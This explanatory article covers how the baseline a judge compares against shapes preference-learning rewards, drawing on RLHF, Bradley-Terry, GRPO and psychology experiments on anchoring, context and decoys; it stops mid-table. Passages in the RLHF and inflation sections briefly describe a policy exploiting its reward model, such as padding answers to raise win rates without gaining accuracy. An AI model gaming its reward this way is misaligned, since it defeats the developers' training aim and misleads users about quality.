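# How the choice of comparison baseline shapes what preference learning rewards

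## What is a comparison baseline, and where does it enter preference learning?

Preference learning is a family of methods for training an AI system on judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an output good but people can recognise a good one. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with much of ChatGPT's success.

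In every version of preference learning, a judge, either a person or another language model, gives a verdict on an output. That verdict depends on what the judge compares the output with, which might be another output on the same screen or only a private sense of what a seven out of ten looks like. A comparison baseline, or baseline for short, is the output or model that the judge compares a candidate with. Many papers call it an anchor, but in psychology "anchoring" means the influence of a number or example seen first on later judgments.

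### One prompt, two answers, four formats

Suppose the prompt "Why does ice float?" has two candidate answers. Answer A is one correct sentence: water expands by about 9% as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it. Answer B is three friendly paragraphs long and compares water molecules to dancers holding each other at arm's length. It also includes the false claim that ice is half as dense as water.

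In a *fixed-baseline comparison*, the judge compares each answer with the same third answer, such as an older model's "Ice floats because it is light". If answers A and B both win, the verdicts show that the judge prefers both to the baseline, but not which of the two is better. The verdicts would be the same if the baseline were very poor. Repeating the comparison over many prompts or judges gives a win rate, the share of comparisons that a candidate wins against a stated opponent. Win rates can distinguish candidates as long as some of them sometimes lose.

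In a *head-to-head comparison*, the judge sees A beside B. Suppose B wins because the judge enjoys the dancers and does not know the density of ice. This verdict shows which answer the judge preferred, but not how good either one is, so both might be excellent or useless. Lambert stresses that the winning answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that models can still learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the judge prefers the winner, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually discard this rating before training and keep only the winner.

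A *rating* is a score given to one answer on its own. For example, a judge might give A a 7 and B an 8. Each score shows how good the judge considers the answer, but it depends on a mental comparison that nobody can inspect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the usual reason for preferring pairs: a rater who cannot choose between 7.3 and 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

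A *reference answer* is shown to the judge as a guide to what is correct or good. The judge isn't asked whether a candidate answer beats it. Suppose the reference includes the fact that ice has about 92% of the density of water. The judge now catches the mistake in B and rates A at 9 and B at 4. These ratings measure agreement with the reference, so they may not reflect merits that the reference lacks, such as a good analogy. The grading prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) instructs the judge to compare the answer with a reference, correct any mistakes and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends grading against a reference for factual tasks in which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

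So with the same two answers, B beats A under two of the formats, loses badly under a third, and ties under the fourth.

Real evaluations often mix the formats. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an automatic test in which the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, sees a prompt, a reference answer and two candidate answers, one of them always from the same older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0301. The test covers 350 prompts, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. A win earns 10 points, a tie 5 and a loss 0, with significant wins and losses counted three times. The model's score is the average. It looks like a rating from 0 to 10, but it is a weighted win rate against one early chatbot, so an 8 on this test means something different from an 8 given by a judge rating a single answer.

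### From verdicts to a reward

A verdict covers only the outputs that the judge saw, but training needs scores for a vast number of others. The standard pipeline gets these scores from a reward model, which is trained on judgments to give each output a number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic version of this pipeline, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

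InstructGPT began as GPT-3, fine-tuned on demonstrations, which are answers written by hired contractors, for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so ranking collects comparisons efficiently. A reward model was then fitted to the pairs. In the last stage, the policy, meaning the model in training, wrote outputs for about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring outputs more likely.

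A reward model is only a stand-in for the judges, and a policy that chases its scores hard enough will find outputs that score well for bad reasons. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output that the policy $\pi$ generates for it, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

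The comparison baseline enters this pipeline when the contractors rank outputs. In the last stage, the reward model scores each output alone, but its scores still depend on which outputs were compared during ranking. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, break a dataset of pairs into four parts: a distribution of prompts, two sources of outputs, and the probability that the judges prefer one output to the other. The developer chooses the first three, and the judges determine only the last. For InstructGPT, most of the compared outputs came from the models fine-tuned on demonstrations, so candidates were mostly compared with similar outputs.

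### The Bradley-Terry model

Judges disagree, so the link between verdicts and scores has to run through probabilities. (The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.) The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each output has a score and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

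Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the leader about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs in the data, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The quantity is large when the reward model scores the loser well above the winner.

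Zhang and Ranganath give an example of how strong the Bradley-Terry assumption is. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds of A over B are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which corresponds to a score gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The odds of B over C are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which gives a gap of about 0.85. Gaps add, so A leads C by about 1.25, and the logistic curve converts that lead into a win probability of about 77.8%. This requirement is much stronger than transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If A beat C only 55% of the time, the preferences would still be transitive but would violate Bradley-Terry. When real judges' preferences don't follow the formula, no set of scores fits every pair, and the choice of opponents can then change the learned ranking.

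The InstructGPT results allow a rough check of the Bradley-Terry formula. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to a baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations, 73.4% of the time. They preferred a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks, to the same baseline only 29.8% of the time. The formula predicts from these two figures that InstructGPT should beat the FLAN model about 87% of the time. When labelers compared the two directly, they preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time, give or take 4 points. For a similar model fine-tuned on another collection, T0, the prediction is 88% and the result was 79%. These figures are averages over many prompts, whereas the formula applies to outputs for a single prompt, so the gap does not refute Bradley-Terry. But it is a reason not to infer a head-to-head result from two win rates against a shared baseline.

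The formula also doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predicted probabilities. Since judges compare outputs for the same prompt, the constant can differ between prompts, so a raw score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value and recommends testing a reward model on pairs held out from its training, on its calibration and on the behaviour it produces.

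### Language models as judges

Lambert puts the cost of one human preference judgment at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of one from a language model at less than a cent. To get a judgment from a model, a developer gives a capable model written instructions, the user's prompt and one or two outputs, and asks for a verdict in a fixed form that a program can read. All four formats stay the same when a model replaces the human judge.

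Using a language model as the judge instead of a person changes the kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while data from language models has low noise and high bias. Collecting more verdicts averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias, so the trained model can pick up the judge's biases. Language models tend to prefer their own outputs to those of other models. They can also favor an answer because it comes first or second, so the test in *Chatbot Arena* presents each pair in both orders.

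Developers can use these verdicts to fit a reward model, as they would use human ones, or they can skip the reward model and let the judge supply rewards during training. *RRC* (2026) describes a method of the second kind. For each prompt, the developer collects a small set of baseline answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The judge compares every new output with each of them, and the reward is a constant times the number of wins. The baseline answers do not come from the changing policy, so the standard of comparison stays fixed while the policy improves. However, the reward scale is coarse. With three baseline answers, an output can earn only four different rewards.

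### Group-relative training

Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ outputs, and a reward model or an automatic check scores every one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

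*OR Else* (2026) explains that an output's advantage is positive if it scores above the group's mean and negative if it scores below. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four outputs score 1, 3, 4 and 8. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is about 2.55, so their advantages are about −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. Adding 100 to every score would not change the advantages, so the best of four bad answers gets the same advantage as the best of four good ones if the scores in both groups are spaced the same way. If all four outputs get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

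Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the only correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.65, compared with exactly 1 for each correct answer when four of the eight are correct. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

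### Three things called "baseline" or "reference"

The subtracted mean is called a "baseline" in reinforcement learning, but it is unrelated to a comparison baseline. The starting model in the penalty term adds to the confusion because papers call it the reference model or reference policy. The subtracted mean, the comparison baseline and the reference model all appear in the InstructGPT work.

The *comparison baseline* is the output the judge sees alongside the one being evaluated. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models by counting how often labelers preferred each model's outputs to those of a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The researchers chose that model as the baseline because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". The labelers would have given different verdicts if the baseline had been a different model.

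The judge never sees outputs from the *starting policy* in the penalty term during training. The starting policy limits how far the policy can move to increase reward, but it does not affect the score the reward model gives an output. For InstructGPT, the starting policy was also a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the same kind of model served two unrelated purposes.

The *average subtracted to reduce noise* is plain arithmetic on scores that already exist. Reinforcement learning estimates each update from a handful of samples, and the estimates jump about less when the algorithm first takes away the reward it would typically expect. GRPO uses the group's mean for this. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses a second network that predicts the reward. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the particular output leaves the expected update unchanged. The reason is that the policy's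 probabilities must sum to one, so an equal push on all outputs cancels out. (A group's mean does include the output's own reward, but that only shrinks the expected update by a factor of $(G-1)/G$.)

A positive GRPO advantage means that an output's reward was above its group's mean, but the judge need not have compared the outputs in the group with one another. If the rewards come from comparisons with a fixed baseline, the policy is learning to beat that baseline, however many of its own outputs go into the mean. The outputs serve as baselines for one another only when the judge compares them with each other.

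### Drift, inflation and blind spots

*Drift* is a change over time in what a score means, caused by a change in what it is measured against. If a laboratory switches to a stronger baseline model in June, a 60% win rate in July indicates better answers than a 60% win rate in May. Elo ratings, which leaderboards compute from head-to-head results, can drift similarly when the field of opponents changes.

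*Inflation* is a rise in scores without a matching rise in quality. For example, if a judge scores long answers higher, a policy might learn to write longer answers, and its win rate could climb from 50% to 65% while its answers get no more accurate.

A *blind spot* is a difference in quality that a judgment format cannot capture. Answer B's false claim about the density of ice created such a difference. Both answers beat the fixed baseline, the older model's line about ice being light, so they received the same verdict.

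## How does the question asked change a person's judgment?

The formats used in preference learning are much older than language models. Psychologists were already using comparisons to scale handwriting, English compositions and children's drawings in the 1920s. Later experiments showed that people judge the same thing differently depending on how the question is asked. Some of these effects change only the number a judge writes down, and a developer can often correct for them afterwards. Others change which output the judge prefers, and adjusting the scores can't recover the preference the judge would have given if asked differently.

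### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that people contradict themselves. Someone who sees the same two handwriting samples on several occasions won't always pick the same one. Thurstone supposed that each sample produces an impression of excellence that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The law connects the typical values to the verdicts:

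$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two typical values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much each impression fluctuates, and $r$ is the correlation between the fluctuations. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. The term $x_{12}$ is the share of judgments that sample 1 wins, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, so a share of 50% gives 0 and a share of 84% gives about 1.

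In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, every impression fluctuates equally and independently, and the law reduces to $S_1 - S_2 = 1.414\,x_{12}$. This is nearly the Bradley-Terry model, but with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The choice of curve hardly matters here: given Zhang and Ranganath's win rates of 60% and 70%, Thurstone's version predicts that A beats C 78.2% of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 77.8%.

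The assumption of equal fluctuation matters more. Suppose two answers differ in quality by one unit. If the impressions of both have a standard deviation of 1, the better answer wins about 76% of comparisons. If one answer is ambiguous and impressions of it have a standard deviation of 3, the better answer wins only 62%. A reward model fitted under the equal-fluctuation assumption would then score the two answers as closer in quality than they are.

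The correlation $r$ gives one reason to prefer comparisons to ratings. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both samples, so the mood raises a rating but largely cancels in a comparison. With a correlation of 0.5 in the example above, the better answer wins 84% of the time instead of 76%. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which a fine sample makes its neighbor look worse. He expected contrast to be slight for complex things such as handwriting.

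He derived the law for one person who judges each pair many times. Extending it to a group requires assuming that the group's impressions also follow a bell curve, which he thought safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Preference datasets usually pool many judges, who may be split in this way. If half of them love jokes and half can't stand them, a joke-filled answer gets a middling score that matches neither half's opinion.

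Like the Bradley-Terry model, the law contains only differences between values, so it does not determine a zero point. Thurstone arbitrarily chose one sample, set its value to zero and used its fluctuation as the unit of measurement.

Thurstone also worked out how much weight to give each observed win rate. For a fixed number of judgments, the weight is proportional to $Z^2/(pq)$, where $p$ is the win rate, $q$ is $1-p$ and $Z$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the point with a fraction $p$ of its area to the left. A win rate of 55% therefore gets almost nine times the weight of a win rate of 99%. When a candidate nearly always wins, a few chance verdicts can change its estimated score a lot. This is a statistical argument for a baseline of middling strength, like the one Ouyang and colleagues chose for InstructGPT.

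### Anchoring

Ratings and other numerical estimates can be pulled toward an irrelevant number the judge has just seen, a problem that comparisons avoid because they don't require the judge to produce a number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group given the number 10 and 45 in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce this anchoring effect.

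The starting number can also come from the judge's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upwards, but not by enough.

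In another of their experiments, the starting point came from the form of the question. One group chose values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the odds were 9 to 1 that the true value lay on a particular side of the chosen one. A second group received the first group's median values and stated the odds directly. If the form of the question made no difference, the second group should also have answered 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1. The first group probably started from a best guess and didn't move far enough from it, while the second may have started from even odds.

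Participants in the wheel experiment had to compare the quantity with the number before they answered, so the experiment doesn't show that merely seeing a number on the screen would influence them as much. The nearest equivalent in annotation is an interface where a judge sees someone else's score and has to say whether it is too high. Collecting the judge's own score first removes that influence, however large it is.

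Example scores in the instructions deserve the same caution. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, asked students how dark dot patterns were compared with a standard pattern, which counted as 100. The students could use any numbers they liked. Their numbers averaged much higher when the largest example was 900 than when it was 300, although the patterns were the same.

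### Ratings depend on the other items

Even without a suggested number, a rating depends on the other items that the judge has seen. The psychologist Allen Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes this dependence with range-frequency theory. A judge partly places an item within the range from the worst to the best item seen, and partly ranks it among all of them. The judgment is a weighted average:

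$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i$$

$R_i$ is the proportion of the range that lies below item $i$, $F_i$ is the proportion of items that lie below it, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. In the experiment described below, a weight of 0.5 predicted the results well.

Suppose a judge rates answers from 1 to 10, and an answer sits halfway between the worst and best answers in the session, so $R = 0.5$. In one session, eight of the ten other answers are worse than this one. Then $F = 0.8$, the judgment is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$, and the rating is $1 + 9 \times 0.65$, or about 6.9. In another session, only two of the ten are worse. Then $F = 0.2$, the judgment is 0.35, and the rating is about 4.2. The second rating is almost three points lower because the answer came after mostly better answers instead of mostly worse ones.

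The example kept the worst and best answers the same in both sessions. If the range changes too, the gap between the answer's two ratings widens. Suppose the answer has a quality of 50 on some underlying scale, and the answers range from 0 to 60 in the poor session and from 40 to 100 in the good one. With the same ranks as before, the answer is rated about 8.4 in the poor session and 2.7 in the good one.

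Shifts of this size are realistic. Parducci lists ten comparisons from published experiments in which people rated qualities such as the size of squares, the sweetness of drinks and the pleasantness of faces. In all ten, people rated an item near the middle of the range lower when high values were common than when low values were common. The differences ranged from 11% to 42% of the full rating scale.

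The theory also implies that two groups can win the same average amount but differ in average satisfaction. In one experiment, participants turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction with each win from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range, and the other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents per card, but the first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. The theory predicted 4.5 and 3.5. It also predicts that replacing half of the first group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins would lower the average rating to 4.0, because every smaller win would then look worse.

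The formula for the mean rating has the same shape:

$$\bar{J} = 0.5 + w\,\frac{\bar{S} - \text{midpoint}}{\text{range}}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average value of the items and the midpoint lies halfway between the worst and the best. If every answer in a session improves by the same amount, $\bar{S}$ and the midpoint rise together, and the mean rating stays where it was. A judge who compared answers only with others from the same session would therefore give a better model the same average score as its predecessor. Real judges also remember answers from elsewhere, so the actual effect should be weaker than this, but the direction is a reason to distrust comparisons between average ratings collected months apart.

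### Does context change perception or only the rating?

After a run of good answers, a judge may give the next one a low rating because it looks worse to them, or because it looks the same but they are saving the high numbers for something better. Ratings alone can't separate these explanations, so Mellers and Birnbaum combined ratings with judgments of pairs.

Some students saw patterns of 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90 dots among five extra patterns with few dots, and others saw the same six among five extra patterns with many dots. When they rated the darkness of each pattern, the extra patterns changed the ratings as range-frequency theory predicts. Among sparse patterns, the ratings of 12 and 18 dots were further apart than those of 60 and 90. Among dense patterns, the ratings of 60 and 90 were further apart. The effect remained large on a 100-point scale, even though the instructions fixed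 the lightest pattern at 1 and the darkest at 100.

Another 80 students judged the difference or ratio in darkness between the two patterns in each pair. If the context had changed how dark the patterns looked, students in the two contexts should have disagreed about which pairs were furthest apart. But they ranked the pairs in nearly the same order, and the darkness values inferred from their judgments were almost identical. So the context had changed how students used the scale without changing how dark the patterns looked to them.

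This helps preference learning, because comparisons can recover an ordering that ratings from different sessions would scramble. If developers need ratings, they can put the same few outputs into every session, as Mellers and Birnbaum did with their six patterns, and use them to line up the scales. Subtracting each session's average is riskier, because if one session contained better answers, the subtraction would remove that real difference along with the effect of the judge's habits.

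The result did not hold in a third experiment, however, where students compared the darkness of dot patterns with the size of circles and the context changed the inferred values. Mellers and Birnbaum suggest that people compare unlike things by where each stands among its own kind, so they judge whether a pattern is as dark for a pattern as a circle is large for a circle. A judge choosing between a terse proof and a chatty explanation may be doing something similar. A conference abstract, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, also describes an effect on perception. People judged the similarity of colors without categorizing or rating them, and the perceived similarities still changed when 90% of the colors came from one category instead of 50%.

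### Alone or side by side

Mellers and Birnbaum's dots differed in only one quality, but most outputs differ in several, and the question can then change how much each quality counts. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new, while Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries, and the others saw only one.

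Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for A or $20 for B, according to Read the Sequences, a site that collects essays on reasoning. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for A and $27 for B. The reversal was highly significant overall, but the preference for A among students who saw only one dictionary was weak when taken separately (p = 0.1).

Hsee explains the reversal by how easy each attribute is to evaluate. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little influence when they judge one dictionary alone. When they see both dictionaries, they can easily tell that 20,000 entries is better than 10,000. Attributes that are hard to evaluate alone therefore have more influence when people compare options side by side.

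Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report a second experiment in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. Students set salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and one who had written 70 programs in the relevant language instead of 10. Students who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with better grades and $26,800 to the experienced one. Students who saw both offered $31,200 to the one with better grades and $33,200 to the experienced one. The difference was clear when students saw the candidates separately but weak when they saw them together. In the first experiment, the weak difference was in separate evaluation, so the two experiments together make a better case for the reversal than either does alone.

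If the explanation is right, giving people the missing information should have the same effect as giving them a second option. Hsee and colleagues tested this with 294 students, each of whom rated one applicant's potential from 0 to 10 on the basis of one score in an unfamiliar exam. These are the average ratings:

| What the rater knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
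|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without further information, the raters barely distinguished the worst applicant from the best. When they knew the average, they separated applicants above it from those below it but made little distinction within each group. Similarly, when candidates are compared with a fixed baseline, those on the same side of it tend to get the same verdict. Only the raters who knew both ends of the range clearly separated all four scores.

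Range information also removed a reversal in how students priced two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was given as a distortion figure that meant little to most of them. Students offered $256 for the worse-sounding player and $212 for the better-sounding one when the players were shown separately, but $204 and $228 when they were shown side by side. When students learned the range of distortion figures on the market, they offered more for the better-sounding player than for the other in both cases.

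Differences in how people use a scale don't explain these effects. The students gave every price in dollars, and the ranking of the options changed, so no rescaling of the prices would make the two conditions agree. The remedy is to change what the judge knows. In written answers, accuracy is often hard to judge and friendliness is easy. Seeing a second answer helps the judge assess accuracy only if it exposes the mistake. In the ice example, answer B still won side by side because the judge didn't know the density of ice.

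Comparing options side by side does not necessarily improve people's judgment. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of a dispute between neighbors, in which one settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each of them $500. Side by side, 75% found the first settlement more acceptable. When participants rated each settlement alone, 71% rated the equal split higher. Neither group made a factual error, but they gave fairness different weights. Chatbot users usually read one answer at a time, so a policy trained on side-by-side judgments may learn to improve qualities they would hardly notice.

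Later work supports the part of the pattern that concerns items judged alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinnerware set valued 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets side by side valued the larger one more. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, call their replication of that paper mostly successful. A conference abstract, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports that among 403 participants the preference for the smaller option was 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations in three experiments, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 originally. There was weaker support for the expected preference for the larger option when people saw both.

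### Adding a third option

Adding a third option might change how people choose between the first two. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) describes the classic case, the decoy effect, also called the attraction effect. People choose between A and B, and the experimenter adds a decoy that resembles A but is worse. People then choose A more often, although A and B haven't changed.

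Dozens of studies report the decoy effect, but Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it mostly appears when numbers describe every attribute. They ran 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 participants, using options that people could taste, see or recognize, and found no decoy effect in any of them. In one study, adding a watered-down grape drink reduced the share of people choosing the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, the opposite of the decoy effect. They also failed to replicate five earlier papers that reported the effect with realistic options.

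The most informative experiments changed only how the options were presented. People chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with or without a decoy offering a 23% chance of $507. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the same probabilities, the share went from 24% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similarly, when televisions had numerical scores for picture quality, a decoy raised the share choosing the favored television from 33% to 57%, but it had no such effect when people saw sample images.

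A judge reading several answers is more like a person tasting drinks than a person reading numbers, so decoys may do little harm in ordinary head-to-head comparison. The risk is greater if the interface lists scores for accuracy, style and safety beside each answer. Frederick and colleagues found one hint of this. When people rated the television images themselves before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. In a similar test with gambles, however, there was no decoy effect when people estimated the probabilities first.

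Where a decoy effect occurs, it changes which output the judge prefers, so rescaling can't fix it. It would also undermine the usual practice of splitting a ranking into pairs, because a Bradley-Terry fit treats each pair as if the judge had not seen the other outputs. Developers can test for the effect by showing some of the pairs again without the other outputs.

The same caution applies to best-worst scaling, in which the judge sees a small set, usually four items, and picks only the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. Like paired comparison, the format has no zero point, but it avoids the problem of strict and lenient raters because judges don't give numerical scores.

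These experiments all tested people, so their findings are only hypotheses about language-model judges. A model that grades each answer in a fresh conversation sees no earlier answers, so a run of good ones can't lower the rating. This effect is possible when twenty answers share one prompt, and example scores in the grading instructions could anchor the model's ratings as numbers do for people. A developer can check for both effects by grading the same answer alongside different answers and with different example scores. Showing each pair in both orders, as the test in *Chatbot Arena* does, controls only for position.

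## Can the choice of baseline change which output gets the highest reward?

The choice of baseline can change which output gets the highest reward if the judges' preferences depart far enough from the Bradley-Terry model. Output X can then get the highest reward under one baseline and output Y under another, even with unlimited data and judges who make no mistakes. If the preferences fit the model, the same output gets the highest reward under every baseline.

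### When every baseline picks the same winner

Under Bradley-Terry, raising an output's score always raises its chance of beating a given baseline, so the output with the highest score has the highest win rate whether the baseline is weak, strong or any mixture of the two. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, if Bradley-Terry holds, the policy with the highest possible win rate against one baseline also has the highest possible win rate against every other.

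Suppose two outputs score 2 and 1. Against a baseline that scores −1, they win 95% and 88% of the time. Against a baseline that scores 3, they win 27% and 12%. The stronger baseline lowers both win rates but does not change which output has the higher one.

The argument requires only that outputs keep the same order against every opponent. This holds for the logistic curve and for any other formula in which an output's chance of winning rises with its own score, such as the version of Thurstone's law with equal fluctuations.

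The guarantee covers only the best policy, though. For example, a steady policy's outputs might all score 1, while an erratic policy's outputs score 3 half the time and −2 the other half. Against a baseline that scores 0, the steady policy wins 73% of the time and the erratic one 54%. Against a baseline that scores 3, the steady policy wins 12% and the erratic one 25%. So changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of two imperfect policies, even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly.

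The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the size of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. In the first example, the two outputs' win rates differ by 7 percentage points against the weak baseline and 15 points against the strong one. If the win rate is the reward, the same penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model when the baseline is weak.

### Why win rate is the target

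Zhang and Ranganath also give a reason to care about win rates. They ask which ways of evaluating a policy depend only on the preference data, and they set two conditions.

The first condition, preference-consistency, concerns the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the policy and baseline each have one fixed output. The policy's evaluation must then be a strictly increasing function of the probability that judges prefer its output to the baseline's. A measure that breaks this condition could give a high evaluation to a policy whose only output the judges reject.

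The second condition, prevalence-consistency, concerns mixtures. If a policy acts like one model 70% of the time and like another 30%, its evaluation must be 70% of the first model's plus 30% of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines. Otherwise the measure gives outputs, prompts or baselines a weight that differs from how often they occur. Ranking accuracy, a common test, breaks this condition. It checks whether a model puts stored pairs of outputs in the right order, even though the model might almost never write either output.

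Any policy is a mixture of single outputs, and the same goes for prompts and baselines. The second condition therefore turns every evaluation into a weighted average of the simplest cases, and the first condition says what each of those is worth. The only evaluations left have this form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \text{ on } x)\big)\Big]$$

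Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an output from the policy, $y_0$ is an output from the baseline and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate.

The choice of $h$ can change which model scores higher. A model that wins 60% of the time on every prompt has a higher ordinary win rate than one that wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 10% on the rest, for an average of 54.5%. If $h$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the second model scores higher, averaging 1.20 compared with 0.41 for the first.

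Standard RLHF implicitly uses the log-odds that an output $y$ beats a baseline output $y_0$. Under Bradley-Terry, these log-odds equal $r(y) - r(y_0)$, so their average is the policy's mean reward minus a constant that depends only on the baseline. The constant doesn't affect training, which is why the last stage of RLHF can score each output without comparing it to a baseline. If Bradley-Terry fails, the baseline's effect no longer reduces to such a constant.

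The averaging condition rules out some reasonable aims. The developer of a medical chatbot may care most about its worst answers, and the developer of a story generator may want variety, but neither aim is an average over single outputs. Those developers need a value judgment that the comparisons don't supply. For developers whose aim is such an average, the theorem is a good argument for win rate. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, also evaluate policies by win rate against a stated opponent, but they do so because they doubt that a true numerical reward exists when comparisons are the only evidence for it.

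### Two baselines, two winners

The theorem leaves the choice of opponent open, and that choice can decide the winner. Suppose judges compare outputs X and Y with two baselines, P and Q, and the outputs win these shares of their comparisons:

| | Against P | Against Q |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 40% |
| Y | 70% | 60% |

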